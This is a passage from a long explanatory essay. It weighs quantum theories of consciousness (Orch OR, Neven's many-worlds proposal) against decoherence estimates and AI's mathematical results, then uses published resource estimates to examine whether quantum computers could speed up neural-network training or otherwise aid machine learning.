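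Keeping a superposition intact for 25 milliseconds in warm tissue is very hard, and since 2014 the theory has used times as short as 10⁻⁷ seconds. The shorter time requires a much larger superposition, of about 10¹⁵ tubulins, or one in every ten thousand in the brain. Such rapid collapses are also far too fast to match perception or brain rhythms directly. Penrose and Hameroff suggest that microtubule vibrations at slightly different frequencies interfere to produce slower beats, as two nearly identical musical notes do.

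### How long could a superposition last in the brain?

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly the surroundings would destroy such superpositions, starting with whole neurons. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have each of those ions on both sides of the membrane at once. A single collision with a water molecule reveals which side an ion is on, which ends the superposition. Tegmark estimated that the superposition would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Firing takes 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds, at least a million billion times longer.

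For microtubules, he considered a kink, which is a moving boundary between two regions of the tube with opposite electrical polarisation. He estimated that a superposition of kinks in different places would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. These estimates are rough, but the gap would remain even if they were wrong by several orders of magnitude.

Tegmark also argued that finding another, better protected part of the brain wouldn't help. If different patterns of firing correspond to different perceptions, the protected part has to interact with neurons to affect what a person perceives, and that interaction would destroy its superpositions too.

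Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied to Tegmark in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002). They agreed that superpositions of firing and non-firing neurons were unlikely, but objected that Orch OR contains no superposed kinks. In their version, the atomic nuclei in a tubulin are displaced by only about a femtometre (10⁻¹⁵ metres), roughly ten million times less than Tegmark had assumed. A smaller displacement slows decoherence because the two arrangements affect a passing ion more similarly. They also replaced the kink's net charge with tubulin's weaker dipole field, allowed for screening by water, and calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

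This is still shorter than the original 25 milliseconds. To reach 10 to 100 milliseconds, Hagan and colleagues assumed that a gel of the protein actin surrounds bundles of microtubules and orders the nearby water, keeping disturbances further away. They answered Tegmark's point about neurons by proposing that the gel then liquefies, which lets the microtubules communicate with the rest of the cell.

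Their one good objection to the physics was that in Tegmark's microtubule formula, superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, whereas in real devices cold usually protects them. *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) responds that their reply is wrong about the temperature range in which the calculation applies.

The revised figure supports Orch OR less than it seems to. Most of the increase comes from the tiny displacement, about a hundred-thousandth of an atom's width, and it is hard to see how so small a shift could change the protein's shape. The formula also covers only one nearby ion, while the theory needs billions of tubulins, each surrounded by its own ions, to stay in superposition together. Tegmark's estimate of 10⁻¹³ seconds may well be wrong for Orch OR, but nobody has measured anything close to the time the original theory requires.

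### What experiments have found

*Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a March 2026 review by Arias-Carrión, Ortega-Robles and Manjarrez, found that no study had demonstrated entanglement, long-lived coherence or collapse in neural tissue by the standards physicists apply to quantum devices. Some biological processes, including the magnetic sense of birds, seem to use quantum effects at body temperature. This makes quantum effects in neurons more plausible in principle, but it isn't evidence that neurons have them, let alone that thinking depends on them.

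The most relevant laboratory results come from microtubules outside the brain. When ultraviolet light excites tryptophan, one of tubulin's building blocks, the energy travels about 6.6 nanometres along the microtubule. Ma and Wang think this is hard to explain classically, as energy hopping at random from one molecule to the next. In another experiment, tryptophans in large microtubule networks emitted light cooperatively. But 6.6 nanometres is shorter than a single tubulin unit (about 8 nanometres), and Orch OR needs coherence across at least 10¹⁰ units.

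Anaesthetics shorten the distance to between 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres, according to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*. The experimenters attributed this to anaesthetics altering the electrical screening between tryptophans. Supporters of Orch OR see it as a link to consciousness, but a 12 to 15% reduction in a test tube doesn't explain why a person loses consciousness.

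There is better evidence that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia. Rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules are harder to anaesthetise, and a study in mice broadly replicated this with other drugs. But microtubules also transport material and maintain the structure of neurons, so a drug that affects them could change the response to an anaesthetic without any quantum computation.

Some researchers have also reported a signal in brain scans of living people that follows the heartbeat and weakens as they fall asleep, and have interpreted it as a sign of quantum coherence. Arias-Carrión and colleagues consider blood flow and movement plausible alternative explanations, and call for blinded replications at several sites.

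### A quantum theory of consciousness without Penrose's physics

In their 2026 essay *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven suggest that quantum processes may give rise to consciousness and free will. If so, they write, only AI with access to quantum computation could expand human consciousness. Neven founded and leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, and Spiropulu, a physicist at Caltech, co-founded a quantum networking company, so both have a professional interest in the subject.

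Neven and colleagues set out the theory behind this suggestion in their 2024 paper. They propose that a conscious moment occurs when a superposition forms, rather than when it collapses. They leave out gravity and use textbook quantum mechanics in its many-worlds interpretation, in which every outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. One reason for the change is that if collapse caused experiences in distant entangled particles, people could in principle use them to send messages faster than light.

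Their main evidence is a 2018 experiment on xenon, a gas that works as an anaesthetic. Its isotopes have practically identical chemistry, but only some have nuclear spin, a quantum property. The experimenters gave each of four isotopes to 20 mice and found that the two with nuclear spin were about 30% less potent. Neven and colleagues suggest that the spins might contribute to larger superpositions and so counteract the anaesthetic. They acknowledge that the study needs replicating, and planned tests on fruit flies and brain organoids (small pieces of lab-grown neural tissue). Spiropulu and Neven report that early data, unpublished when they wrote, again show different potencies.

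Confirmation would be important for the study of anaesthetics, but it wouldn't establish this theory of consciousness. Nuclear spins can influence ordinary chemical reactions that involve pairs of unpaired electrons, as Neven and colleagues themselves mention. A spin could change how well xenon works without being part of any conscious superposition. A more direct test would be to entangle a person's brain with a quantum computer and ask whether their experience became richer, but no existing technology can do this.

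The theory also doesn't clearly explain free will. Spiropulu and Neven argue that deterministic hardware can't make genuine choices and that adding randomness doesn't change this. But in the many-worlds interpretation, the whole set of branches evolves deterministically, so it isn't clear how forming a superposition could be a choice either.

For AI, the biggest difference between Neven's theory and Penrose's is that Neven's uses textbook quantum mechanics, which is computable. Even if Neven's theory is entirely correct, it gives no reason to think that classical AI must be less intelligent than people.

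### Capability and consciousness

An AI system can do a scientist's or a lawyer's job if its work is good enough, whether or not it feels anything. Neven and colleagues make a similar distinction with the example of a toothache, which fills a person's consciousness without involving much intelligence. If consciousness requires quantum hardware, a classical system that matched people at every task would not be conscious. That would matter a great deal for how people ought to treat the system, but it wouldn't limit what the system could do.

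Penrose can't accept this separation, because he believes that understanding requires consciousness and affects what mathematicians can achieve. His theory should therefore be easier to test against AI's results in mathematics, and some of these seem to count against it. A trained model is a fixed algorithm, usually with some random numbers added, and GPT-6 Astra has solved almost all the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, so problems of that difficulty evidently don't require non-computable thought.

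The results don't refute Penrose's conclusion, though, because it concerns everything that mathematicians could ever establish. A benchmark has a finite number of questions, and an algorithm can produce any finite list of answers by storing them. For the same reason, no finite list of human theorems could prove him right. These benchmarks also don't test whether a model can recognise that a new axiom is true, which is closer to what Penrose means by understanding.

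AI models make the standard objection to his argument more concrete. They make mistakes and sometimes contradict themselves but still do good mathematics, so an algorithm doesn't have to be consistent to be good at mathematics. Constructing G(F) for a given system is also mechanical, and computers have been checking proofs of Gödel's theorem since the 1980s. A consistent program cannot prove its own consistency, but no mathematician has shown that people can prove theirs either.

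## Could a quantum computer train today's neural networks faster?

A large frontier training run takes about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. IBM plans to run programs of 10⁸ gates on Starling, an error-corrected quantum computer it is developing. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) expects quantum computers to have broad practical uses once they can run between 10⁹ and 10¹² operations.

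These numbers are in different units, so they don't measure how far quantum hardware lags behind. A training operation adds or multiplies two numbers, and a single multiplication would take hundreds of quantum gates. But a quantum algorithm may need far fewer steps than a classical one, as Shor's does for factoring. The numbers do rule out running the existing training procedure on a quantum computer one operation at a time. A quantum computer would need a different procedure that reaches equally good weights in a tiny fraction of the steps, and the saving would have to outweigh four disadvantages.

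### Slow logical gates

Error correction makes quantum gates slow. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimated the time for one Toffoli gate in the surface code, a leading error-correcting code for qubits arranged in a grid. Superconducting qubits need about a microsecond for each round of error checks. A Toffoli gate uses up a specially prepared quantum state, and preparing it takes 5.5 rounds multiplied by the code distance, a measure of how many errors the code can withstand. At a distance of 30, enough for billions of gates, the gate takes

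30 × 5.5 × 1 microsecond ≈ 170 microseconds.

For trapped ions the estimate is about 17 milliseconds. A classical chip does comparable logic in well under a nanosecond.

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, made much more generous assumptions. They imagined a future quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits, all working at once, and gates that take 10 microseconds each. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 200 gates in sequence, and the machine has room for 21 multipliers, so it can do about 10,500 multiplications a second. They compared it with a single chip like the one in Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, which does 195 trillion a second. At the quantum computer's rate, 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take over a million billion years.

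### Loading classical data

The text, images and starting weights for training are in classical memory. If loading each bit takes only one gate, Hoefler and colleagues' machine can load one gigabit a second, a ten-thousandth of the GPU's rate. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take over two hours to load, compared with less than a second for the GPU. Ordinary training uses the weights again for every batch, so if a quantum computer had to reload them each time, loading alone would make it slower than the GPU.

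Many proposals therefore assume quantum random-access memory (QRAM). Ordinary memory takes an address and returns the data stored there. QRAM would take a superposition of addresses and attach the right data to each one:

Σ aᵢ|i⟩|0⟩ → Σ aᵢ|i⟩|xᵢ⟩.

In principle, the time for a lookup grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. But the memory still needs hardware for every item, because any item may be part of the superposition, and all of this hardware has to preserve the superposition. Hoefler and colleagues argue that a large QRAM would need error correction, which brings back the bandwidth limit. Comparing a quantum computer that has a trillion working memory elements with a single GPU would also be unfair, because the same amount of hardware could provide a very large number of classical processors.

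Their general advice is to look for problems that need a lot of computation on very little data, but training a language model takes a lot of both.

### Reading out the trained weights

A quantum training algorithm would typically leave the weights as the amplitudes of a quantum state, which nobody can use directly. A measurement gives the position of just one weight and destroys the state, so the computer has to repeat the whole calculation many times to estimate all the weights. Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026) note in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* that even the best possible method needs on the order of d/ε² copies of the state for d weights and an overall error of ε. For a trillion weights and an error of 1%, that is about 10¹⁶ runs, which would take over 300 million years at one second per run.

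Readout is fast when the user wants only one number, such as a weighted average of the results, but a company training a model needs all of the model's weights.

### Classical parallelism and the crossover point

The last disadvantage for quantum computers is that classical training is easy to divide among processors. Wolf and colleagues cite the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which took about a million GPU-hours to train. That would have taken one GPU more than a century, but 2,048 GPUs finished in 21 days.

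Babbush and colleagues derived a simple formula for how this affects the crossover point. Suppose that a quantum computer needs M steps where a classical computer needs Mᵏ, so k is 2 for a quadratic speedup and 4 for a quartic one. A quantum step takes a time t_Q, a classical step takes t_C, and parallel processing makes the classical computer S times faster. The two computers take equally long when

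M t_Q = Mᵏ t_C / S,

so at the crossover

M = (S t_Q / t_C)^(1/(k−1)).

Suppose a quantum step takes 10 milliseconds (about 60 Toffoli gates at the superconducting speed), a classical step takes one microsecond, and the classical computer has a million processors. Then S t_Q / t_C is 10¹⁰. With a quadratic speedup, M is also 10¹⁰, so the quantum computer takes 10⁸ seconds, or about three years. The classical computer needs N = M² = 10²⁰ steps, which also take it 10⁸ seconds. A smaller problem runs faster on the classical computer, and a larger one takes more than three years on either.

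With a quartic speedup, M is about 2,150 and the crossover comes after about 20 seconds. In the quadratic case, most of the difficulty comes from classical parallelism, since the crossover against a single classical processor would come after only 100 seconds. Quantum computers can also work in parallel, but a quadratic speedup benefits less from it. Dividing a search among 100 quantum computers makes it only 10 times faster, because each searches a hundredth of the items and the search time is proportional to the square root of the number of items.

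Babbush and colleagues also analysed a real algorithm, a quantum version of simulated annealing, which looks for good solutions to an optimisation problem by making random changes. For a problem with 512 variables, a quantum step takes 440 milliseconds and a classical step takes 7 nanoseconds. The known quantum speedup is quadratic, and they calculated the other rows to see the effect of a larger speedup.

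| Speedup | Crossover against one processor | With 1,000-fold parallelism | With 1,000,000-fold parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Against 1,000-fold classical parallelism, making Toffoli gates 10 times faster cuts the quadratic crossover time to 8.8 years, and making them 100 times faster cuts it to 32 days. The gates would have to be 1,000 times faster for a crossover within a day.

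Hoefler and colleagues reached the same conclusion a different way. They calculated how much arithmetic each step could contain if the crossover had to come within about two weeks. A quadratic speedup would allow only 0.2 of a 16-bit multiplication per step, while a quartic speedup would allow 2.8 million. They therefore list many current approaches to machine-learning training, for which only quadratic speedups are known, as unlikely to benefit from quantum computing.

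Both groups had reason to hope for a better answer, since Babbush and colleagues work at Google Quantum AI, and Hoefler and his two co-authors were at Microsoft, which is also developing quantum computers. But neither result rules out a larger speedup, and one quantum algorithm for linear algebra seems to offer an exponential one.

### The HHL algorithm

The HHL algorithm is named after Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, who introduced it in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (2008). It addresses the problem of finding the vector x that satisfies Ax = b, given a matrix A and a vector b. Linear systems like this are common in engineering, statistics and machine learning.

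A suitable matrix has special directions, called eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or shrinks a vector. The factor by which it does so is the eigenvalue. Any vector b is a sum of eigenvectors, so solving the system amounts to dividing each part of b by its eigenvalue. The algorithm does this as follows:

1. It stores the N entries of b as the amplitudes of log₂N qubits. For a trillion entries, that is only 40 qubits.
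2. It simulates a physical system whose behaviour depends on A. Each part of b oscillates at a rate set by its eigenvalue, λ, and interference converts this rate into a number in a second group of qubits.
3. It rotates one extra qubit so that the amplitude of its 1 outcome is proportional to 1/λ.
4. It reverses step 2 to erase the stored eigenvalues, then measures the extra qubit. If the result is 1, the amplitudes of the original qubits are now proportional to x. Otherwise it has to try again.

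For example, suppose b is an equal mixture of two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1 and ½. The rotation can give the extra qubit amplitudes of ½ and 1 for the two parts. The measurement then gives 1 with probability 5/8, and when it does, the second part is twice as large as the first, as it should be, because dividing by ½ doubles it.

The running time grows roughly as log(N) s²κ²/ε, where s is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row, κ (the condition number) is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and ε is the error. A good classical method takes time proportional to N, so the difference can be enormous for large N. Later solvers are faster. For example, Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015), in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence*, replaced the factor of 1/ε with a power of log(1/ε).

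Aaronson's 2015 article *Read the fine print* lists the conditions for the exponential speedup. The computer must be able to load b quickly, the matrix must be sparse (mostly zeros) or otherwise easy to simulate, and the condition number must be small. The user must also accept a summary of x, because reading out all N entries takes at least N runs. An ordinary training step fails several of these conditions because the weight matrices are mostly non-zero, they come from classical memory, and the next step needs the whole result.

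### Dequantization

Even when a quantum algorithm passes these tests, a classical one may do almost as well. The best-known case is a quantum algorithm for recommending products, which Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published in 2016. It used a large table of users' product ratings and assumed that a few patterns of taste explained most of them. Its running time grew only with a power of the logarithm of the table's size, exponentially better than any classical algorithm then known. In 2018, Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm for the same problem whose running time also grew only with a power of the logarithm.

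The quantum algorithm relied on data already arranged in memory so that it could quickly load a row of the table as amplitudes, and Tang gave the classical algorithm the same arrangement. Measuring the quantum state picks an entry with a probability proportional to the entry's square. A classical program can use the arrangement to draw the same kind of sample. From a row with the entries 3 and 4, it picks the 3 with a probability of 9/25 and the 4 with a probability of 16/25. Large entries turn up most often, so if the table has only a few patterns, a small sample is enough to find them.

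Žunkovič (2025) gives recommendation systems as the prominent example of dequantization in *Quantum machine learning*, but the method has since been applied much more widely. Kerenidis (2026) acknowledges in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* that Tang and collaborators showed the quantum speedup is only polynomial for a broad class of linear-algebra tasks if the classical algorithm can sample the data in this way.

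Kerenidis, who also has a post at a quantum company, offers two points in defence of the quantum algorithms. A polynomial speedup can still be large, and the dequantized algorithms seem to be slower in practice than ordinary classical ones. Both are reasonable, but the first brings back the crossover calculation, in which everything depends on how large the power is. The second means that the quantum algorithm has to beat ordinary classical software instead, and Kerenidis agrees that nobody can establish this without fast, fault-tolerant hardware and efficient QRAM. (He also cites a new method, quantum oracle sketching, with a proven exponential advantage in some classification tasks.)

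The general HHL algorithm is much harder to dequantize. Harrow and colleagues proved that any quantum computation can be rewritten as a sparse linear system to be solved. A classical algorithm that solved all such systems as quickly as HHL would also reproduce Shor's algorithm and every other quantum speedup, which few experts think possible. A training method could benefit from this only if it turned network training into a sparse linear system.

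### Turning training into a linear system

*Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed such a method. Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step according to the gradient, a list of how the error would change with each weight. HHL can't do this directly, because the gradient usually depends on the weights non-linearly.

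Liu and colleagues use a technique called Carleman linearization, which treats powers of the weights as if they were separate unknowns. Take a single weight u with the update rule

u(t+1) = 0.9u(t) − 0.1u(t)².

If y₁ stands for u and y₂ for u², the rule becomes y₁(t+1) = 0.9y₁(t) − 0.1y₂(t), which is linear. But y₂ now needs a rule too, and squaring the original gives

y₂(t+1) = 0.81y₂(t) − 0.18y₃(t) + 0.01y₄(t).

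The list of unknowns is infinite, so the method cuts it off at some power, which introduces a small error. It then combines the equations for all the training steps into one large linear system.

With a million weights, powers up to the third and 100 steps, this system has about 10²⁰ unknowns. No classical computer could store the solution, but 67 qubits have enough amplitudes to hold it. The quantum computer also loads the starting weights and reads out the final ones only once for the whole series of steps, which avoids much of the loading problem.

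Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the running time for T training steps grows as T or T², multiplied by a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. The network has to be sparse, with few interactions among the weights and few non-zero weights to load and read. The steps have to be small, and training has to be dissipative, meaning that errors shrink from one step to the next. Roughly, this requires the training error to curve upwards in every direction around the current weights, like the inside of a bowl.

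To see whether real networks meet these conditions, the researchers tested an image-recognition network with 7 million weights on classical hardware. They trained it normally, kept only the largest 10% of its weights, and followed the next stage of training. Training was mostly dissipative at first, but then a few unstable directions came to dominate and the bound on the error grew exponentially. They therefore proposed reading out the weights and reloading them every 100 steps, which reduced the network's accuracy. For a network with 103 million weights, they checked only the curvature at the start and found that stable directions dominated.

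These tests are weaker evidence than the theorems. The error estimate left out directions with near-zero curvature, which were extremely common, and the tests did not compare the speed of quantum and classical training. Liu and colleagues also assume that the gradient equation is available as an explicit formula, which they say may not be true of complicated networks.

The paper argues that dequantization is unlikely, because a fast classical method for every dissipative system of this general kind would again let classical computers efficiently simulate any quantum computation. But that argument concerns the hardest systems, and those that come from neural networks could be much easier for classical computers, as recommendation tables turned out to be.

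In *Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Robust Training*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to adversarial training, in which software repeatedly searches for small changes to the inputs that fool the model and then trains the model to resist them. Their theorem applies to a polynomial approximation of this process, and they list the resources needed for loading and readout separately. They demonstrated the method in a simulation with 60 trainable parameters.

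### What the whole procedure would cost

Wolf and colleagues calculated the crossover point for Liu's method in three stages, each including more of the resources the method would actually need. Their main case is 100 training steps of an image-recognition network with only 100 non-zero weights, however large the network is. They counted T gates, which, like Toffoli gates, take a lot of resources to run under error correction.

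| Costs included | Classical competitor | Network size at crossover | Time at crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum linear solver only | Classical linear solver | About 10³ parameters | About 10⁹ seconds (30 years) |
| Solver, loading and readout | Classical linear solver | About 10⁶ parameters | About 10¹⁹ seconds (300 billion years) |
| Full pipeline, including the gradient | Ordinary gradient descent | About 10²¹ parameters | More than 10²⁰ seconds (3 trillion years) |

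In the first comparison, the quantum solver is faster than the classical solver for any network with more than about a thousand parameters. At that size, however, a single run of the quantum solver takes about 30 years, while a laptop can train the network almost instantly. The classical solver is just as slow as the quantum one because it has to solve for all the extra unknowns that Carleman linearization introduces.

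Readout then multiplies the quantum time by the number of runs it needs, which is about r³/ε² for r non-zero weights and an error of ε. For 100 non-zero weights and an error of 1%, that is 10⁶/10⁻⁴ = 10¹⁰ runs. The solver's time also grows as r², so the total grows as r⁵. For 10,000 non-zero weights, the crossover moves to about 10⁸ parameters and 10²⁹ seconds.

The most important comparison in the study is the last, which replaces the classical linear solver with ordinary gradient descent, the method people actually use. By Wolf and colleagues' own formula, gradient descent would do the 100 steps for a million-parameter network in about two days, even on their slow classical processor. At that size, the quantum method is faster than the classical linear solver, which nobody would choose, but it still takes 10¹⁹ seconds.

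### Why computing the gradient removes the advantage

The quantum solver needs to know the coefficients of the linear system, and these come from the gradient of the network being trained. To calculate a gradient, a classical computer has to process every weight, so the cost is proportional to the number of weights, d. If computing one gradient costs c × d, the two methods compare as follows:

- Gradient descent over 100 steps: about 100 × c × d.
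- Quantum method over 100 steps: c × d for one gradient, plus the quantum solver, loading and readout.

The quantum part grows only with the logarithm of d, but that no longer helps much, because both totals now grow in proportion to d. Instead of an exponential advantage, the quantum method can be at most 100 times faster however large the network is, because it handles 100 steps at once.

Handling more steps at once would raise this limit but make the linear system harder to solve. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the errors were already growing too quickly to go much beyond 100 steps. The calculation also favors the quantum method, because Wolf and colleagues count only one gradient, and the system needs second and higher derivatives of the error too.

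A short rule that could generate each coefficient when the solver needed it would avoid this problem. Wolf and colleagues suggest that networks with a lot of symmetry, shared weights or only local connections might have such a rule, but they say none is available for a general dense network. Removing most of the weights from an ordinary network isn't enough, because the computer may still have to read all the remaining ones.

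Sparsity is just as serious a problem. For the solver and readout to keep their advantage over the classical solver, the number of non-zero weights has to grow more slowly than the fifth root of the network's size. The fifth root of a trillion is about 250, so a trillion-parameter network could have only a few hundred non-zero weights, too few to expect coherent text from it. Liu and colleagues kept 10% of the weights in their tests. At that proportion, Wolf and colleagues find no network size at which the quantum method overtakes the classical one once they include readout.

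### How much depends on the assumptions

Several of the assumptions favour the quantum computer. Wolf and colleagues allow 10 nanoseconds per gate, about 17,000 times faster than Babbush and colleagues' estimate for a Toffoli gate. Their classical computer does only 10⁹ operations a second, about 200,000 times fewer than the A100 chip. They don't count failed runs or the preparation of the special states that T gates use up. They assume that training is dissipative throughout, which excludes the flat and downward-curving directions found in typical networks. The quantum computer has to return only 100 weights, while gradient descent returns all of them.

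Wolf and colleagues put the quantum computer at a disadvantage by assuming an older solver, whose running time grows as κ²/ε², where κ is the condition number and ε is the error. They used it because it was the only solver with a published estimate of the resources it needs under error correction. The running time of the solver Liu and colleagues had in mind grows roughly as κ log(1/ε). For κ of about 200 and ε of 1%, the newer solver would be around 400,000 times faster if the constant factors were similar, which nobody has established.

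That improvement is large, but smaller than the combined effect of the favourable gate time and the slow classical processor. Correcting all three would make the network at the crossover several thousand times larger. Reducing readout to the theoretical minimum of about r/ε² runs would save another factor of 10,000. Even with the newer solver, perfect readout and 10-nanosecond gates, the 100 steps would take centuries.

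Wolf and colleagues also note that their times are for sequential processing. Because the readout runs are independent, many quantum computers could share them, but this wouldn't shorten any single run. Classical training can already use 100,000 GPUs, so parallel processing on both sides may well make the comparison worse for the quantum computer.

The study covers a single pipeline and doesn't prove that quantum training is impossible. Someone may find a faster way to read out the weights, or redesign the surrounding procedure so that it needs only part of the solution. But a better solver alone would not be enough. As long as a classical computer has to calculate a gradient over all the weights before the quantum computer can start, the quantum method can save at most the time spent on the remaining steps.

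## What could quantum computers add to machine learning?

Quantum computers could be useful to AI even if they don't train today's neural networks any faster. Spiropulu and Neven expect the two technologies to merge into "Quantum AI", meaning AI that can call on a quantum computer for calculations that classical hardware can't do. They argue that an AI system able to make such calls will be more valuable than an otherwise similar system that can't.

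Spiropulu and Neven's simplest example is factoring. Mathematicians have looked for an efficient classical method for about fifty years without finding one, so the two doubt that training would ever enable a classical AI to factor a 2,048-bit number. They say a quantum computer could do it in hours. That is plausible, but few people need AI to factor numbers, so the value of Quantum AI depends on how many useful tasks resemble factoring. Their main candidates are optimisation, training data from quantum simulations, and sensors that pass quantum states directly to a quantum computer.

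### Optimisation and the other known speedups

Many problems in engineering and finance require finding the best of a vast number of combinations. Spiropulu and Neven say quantum algorithms can often reach a solution of a given quality in quadratically fewer steps, and sometimes in exponentially fewer. They count at least seventy quantum algorithms that scale better than classical ones, and think it plausible that an AI with a quantum computer would beat a purely classical AI at chess or Go.

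A quadratic speedup would rarely be enough to beat classical hardware in a practical time, so the number of tasks with larger speedups matters more. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) collects tasks with good evidence of such a speedup. The team comes from the Open Quantum Institute in Geneva, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and several universities. Lupa.cz, a Czech technology site, counts 24 tasks in the survey, which isn't presented as exhaustive.

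The survey separates tasks for which researchers can already generate specific cases that defeat the best classical methods from tasks for which they can't. The groups most relevant to AI, along with number theory for comparison, are:

| Type of task | Largest speedup over known classical methods | Specific hard cases available? |
|---|---|---|
| Number theory, including factoring | Greater than any fixed power | Yes |
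| Finding faint patterns in noisy data | Quartic | Yes |
| Tracking how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system | Exponential | Yes |
| Energies and equilibrium properties of molecules and materials | Exponential | No |
| Linear systems of equations | Exponential, under strict conditions | No |

Seven of the 24 tasks are in number theory, and none is training a neural network. Some are optimisation problems, but most of these have unusual structure. Decoded Quantum Interferometry, the algorithm that Spiropulu and Neven cite for an exponential speedup, works best at finding a polynomial that satisfies as many of a long list of constraints as possible. This problem has much more algebraic structure than chess.

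The pattern-finding tasks are closest to machine learning. For example, a shop might look for products that customers tend to buy in groups of four, even though no two or three of them sell together unusually often. With n products and groups of p, the best classical method takes about n^ℓ steps, where ℓ must be larger for fainter patterns. The quantum algorithm takes about n^(ℓ/4) × n^p. For 100 products, groups of four and ℓ = 8, the classical method takes about 10¹⁶ steps and the quantum algorithm about 10¹². But even if each quantum step took only one Toffoli gate, which is estimated to take 170 microseconds on superconducting qubits, the quantum computer would need over five years. A single GPU could do 10¹⁶ operations in about a minute.

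The quantum algorithm also only detects whether such groups exist, and nobody has yet proved that it can identify them. For a related task, a recent classical algorithm has reduced the quantum speedup from quartic to quadratic in some cases.

Kammerlander and colleagues advise people to start from a task with a known quantum advantage and then look for a real problem that has the same form. Starting from the real problem rarely works, they say, because most real problems lack the necessary structure. Their conclusion is sober, given that many of them work for employers that build or sell quantum technology. But their survey covers only running time, so it omits a quantum advantage in memory that applies directly to machine learning.

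### Saving memory with quantum oracle sketching

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small quantum computer can learn from a large classical dataset without storing it. Algorithms such as HHL need to look up data in superposition, an operation called a query, and earlier proposals relied on a huge quantum memory to do this. The paper's method, quantum oracle sketching, builds the query from a stream of ordinary data samples.

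In the simplest version, the dataset gives an answer of 0 or 1 for each of N items. The quantum algorithm needs an operation that flips the sign of the amplitude of every item whose answer is 1. Because amplitudes are complex numbers, the sign can change gradually, by rotation through 180 degrees. The method works as follows:

1. Decide how many samples, M, to use, and set a small angle of 180° × N/M.
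2. Take a random sample, consisting of an item and its answer. If the answer is 1, rotate that item's amplitude by the small angle and leave all the others alone. If it is 0, do nothing.
3. Discard the sample and take the next one.
4. After M samples, each item has come up about M/N times, so the rotations for each item with the answer 1 add up to about 180 degrees.

With N = 1,000 items and M = 1,000,000 samples, each rotation is 0.18 degrees. A given item comes up about 1,000 times, give or take 32, so its total rotation is 180 degrees, give or take about 6. These random differences introduce an error in the superposition proportional to N/M. This is smaller than the known error for general operations of this kind, which is proportional to N²/M, because rotations for different items act on different amplitudes and their errors don't accumulate.

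The quantum computer has to build each query from scratch. An algorithm that makes Q queries also needs each one to be Q times more accurate, so the total number of samples is proportional to NQ². Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this scaling.

For machine learning, the method extends from lists of answers to vectors and matrices, and a quantum linear-algebra algorithm then runs on the result. Suitable measurements of many copies of the final state produce a small classical model, so there is no need to read out every weight. This model can predict the label of any new input with few non-zero features.

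Zhao and colleagues' theorem on classification concerns N items with D features each, such as film reviews described by the words they contain. A quantum computer needs about N samples, and its memory grows only as a power of the logarithm of D. A classical computer with memory of less than about D^0.99 can't do the task with the same number of samples. If the data keep changing while the underlying rule stays roughly the same, such a classical computer needs more samples than any fixed power of N. They prove similar results for linear systems and for dimension reduction, which summarises many measurements in a few numbers.

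Unlike the advantage of Shor's algorithm, this one doesn't depend on an unproved assumption about classical computers. The proof considers a task in which a classical computer has to combine information from separate blocks of N samples. With S bits of memory, it can carry at most S bits from each block to the next, or about S × M/N bits over M samples. If the task requires Q_C bits, then

S × M/N ≥ Q_C.

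The quantum computer uses NQ² samples, and setting M = NQ² gives S ≥ Q_C/Q². For Grover's search, Q is about √N and Q_C is about N, so this bound gives no memory advantage. The proof therefore uses a different problem, in which Q stays constant while Q_C grows almost as fast as N.

### How useful would the memory saving be?

Zhao and colleagues estimated the memory savings on real data, including IMDb film reviews and measurements of gene activity in about 68,000 individual blood cells. The tasks were to classify the items, for example as positive or negative reviews, and to find the single direction along which the data varied most. They estimate that the quantum method would match the accuracy of classical methods with about a million times less memory than those that store the whole dataset, and about ten thousand times less than the streaming methods they tested. It would need fewer than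 60 logical qubits.

For their classifier, the number of qubits is

2 log₂(N + 2D) + log₂(s + 1) + 3,

with both logarithms rounded up, where s is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row or column of the data. Suppose there are 100,000 reviews and 100,000 different words, and the most common word appears in 30,000 reviews. The formula gives 38 + 15 + 3 = 56 qubits. Doubling all three numbers adds only three more.

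But classical memory is cheap, and a phone could hold the 60 million numbers (a million times 60), which take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each. Each logical qubit may take hundreds of physical qubits. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory to store the data has a comparable running time for large N, and may be faster in practice because its gates are faster.

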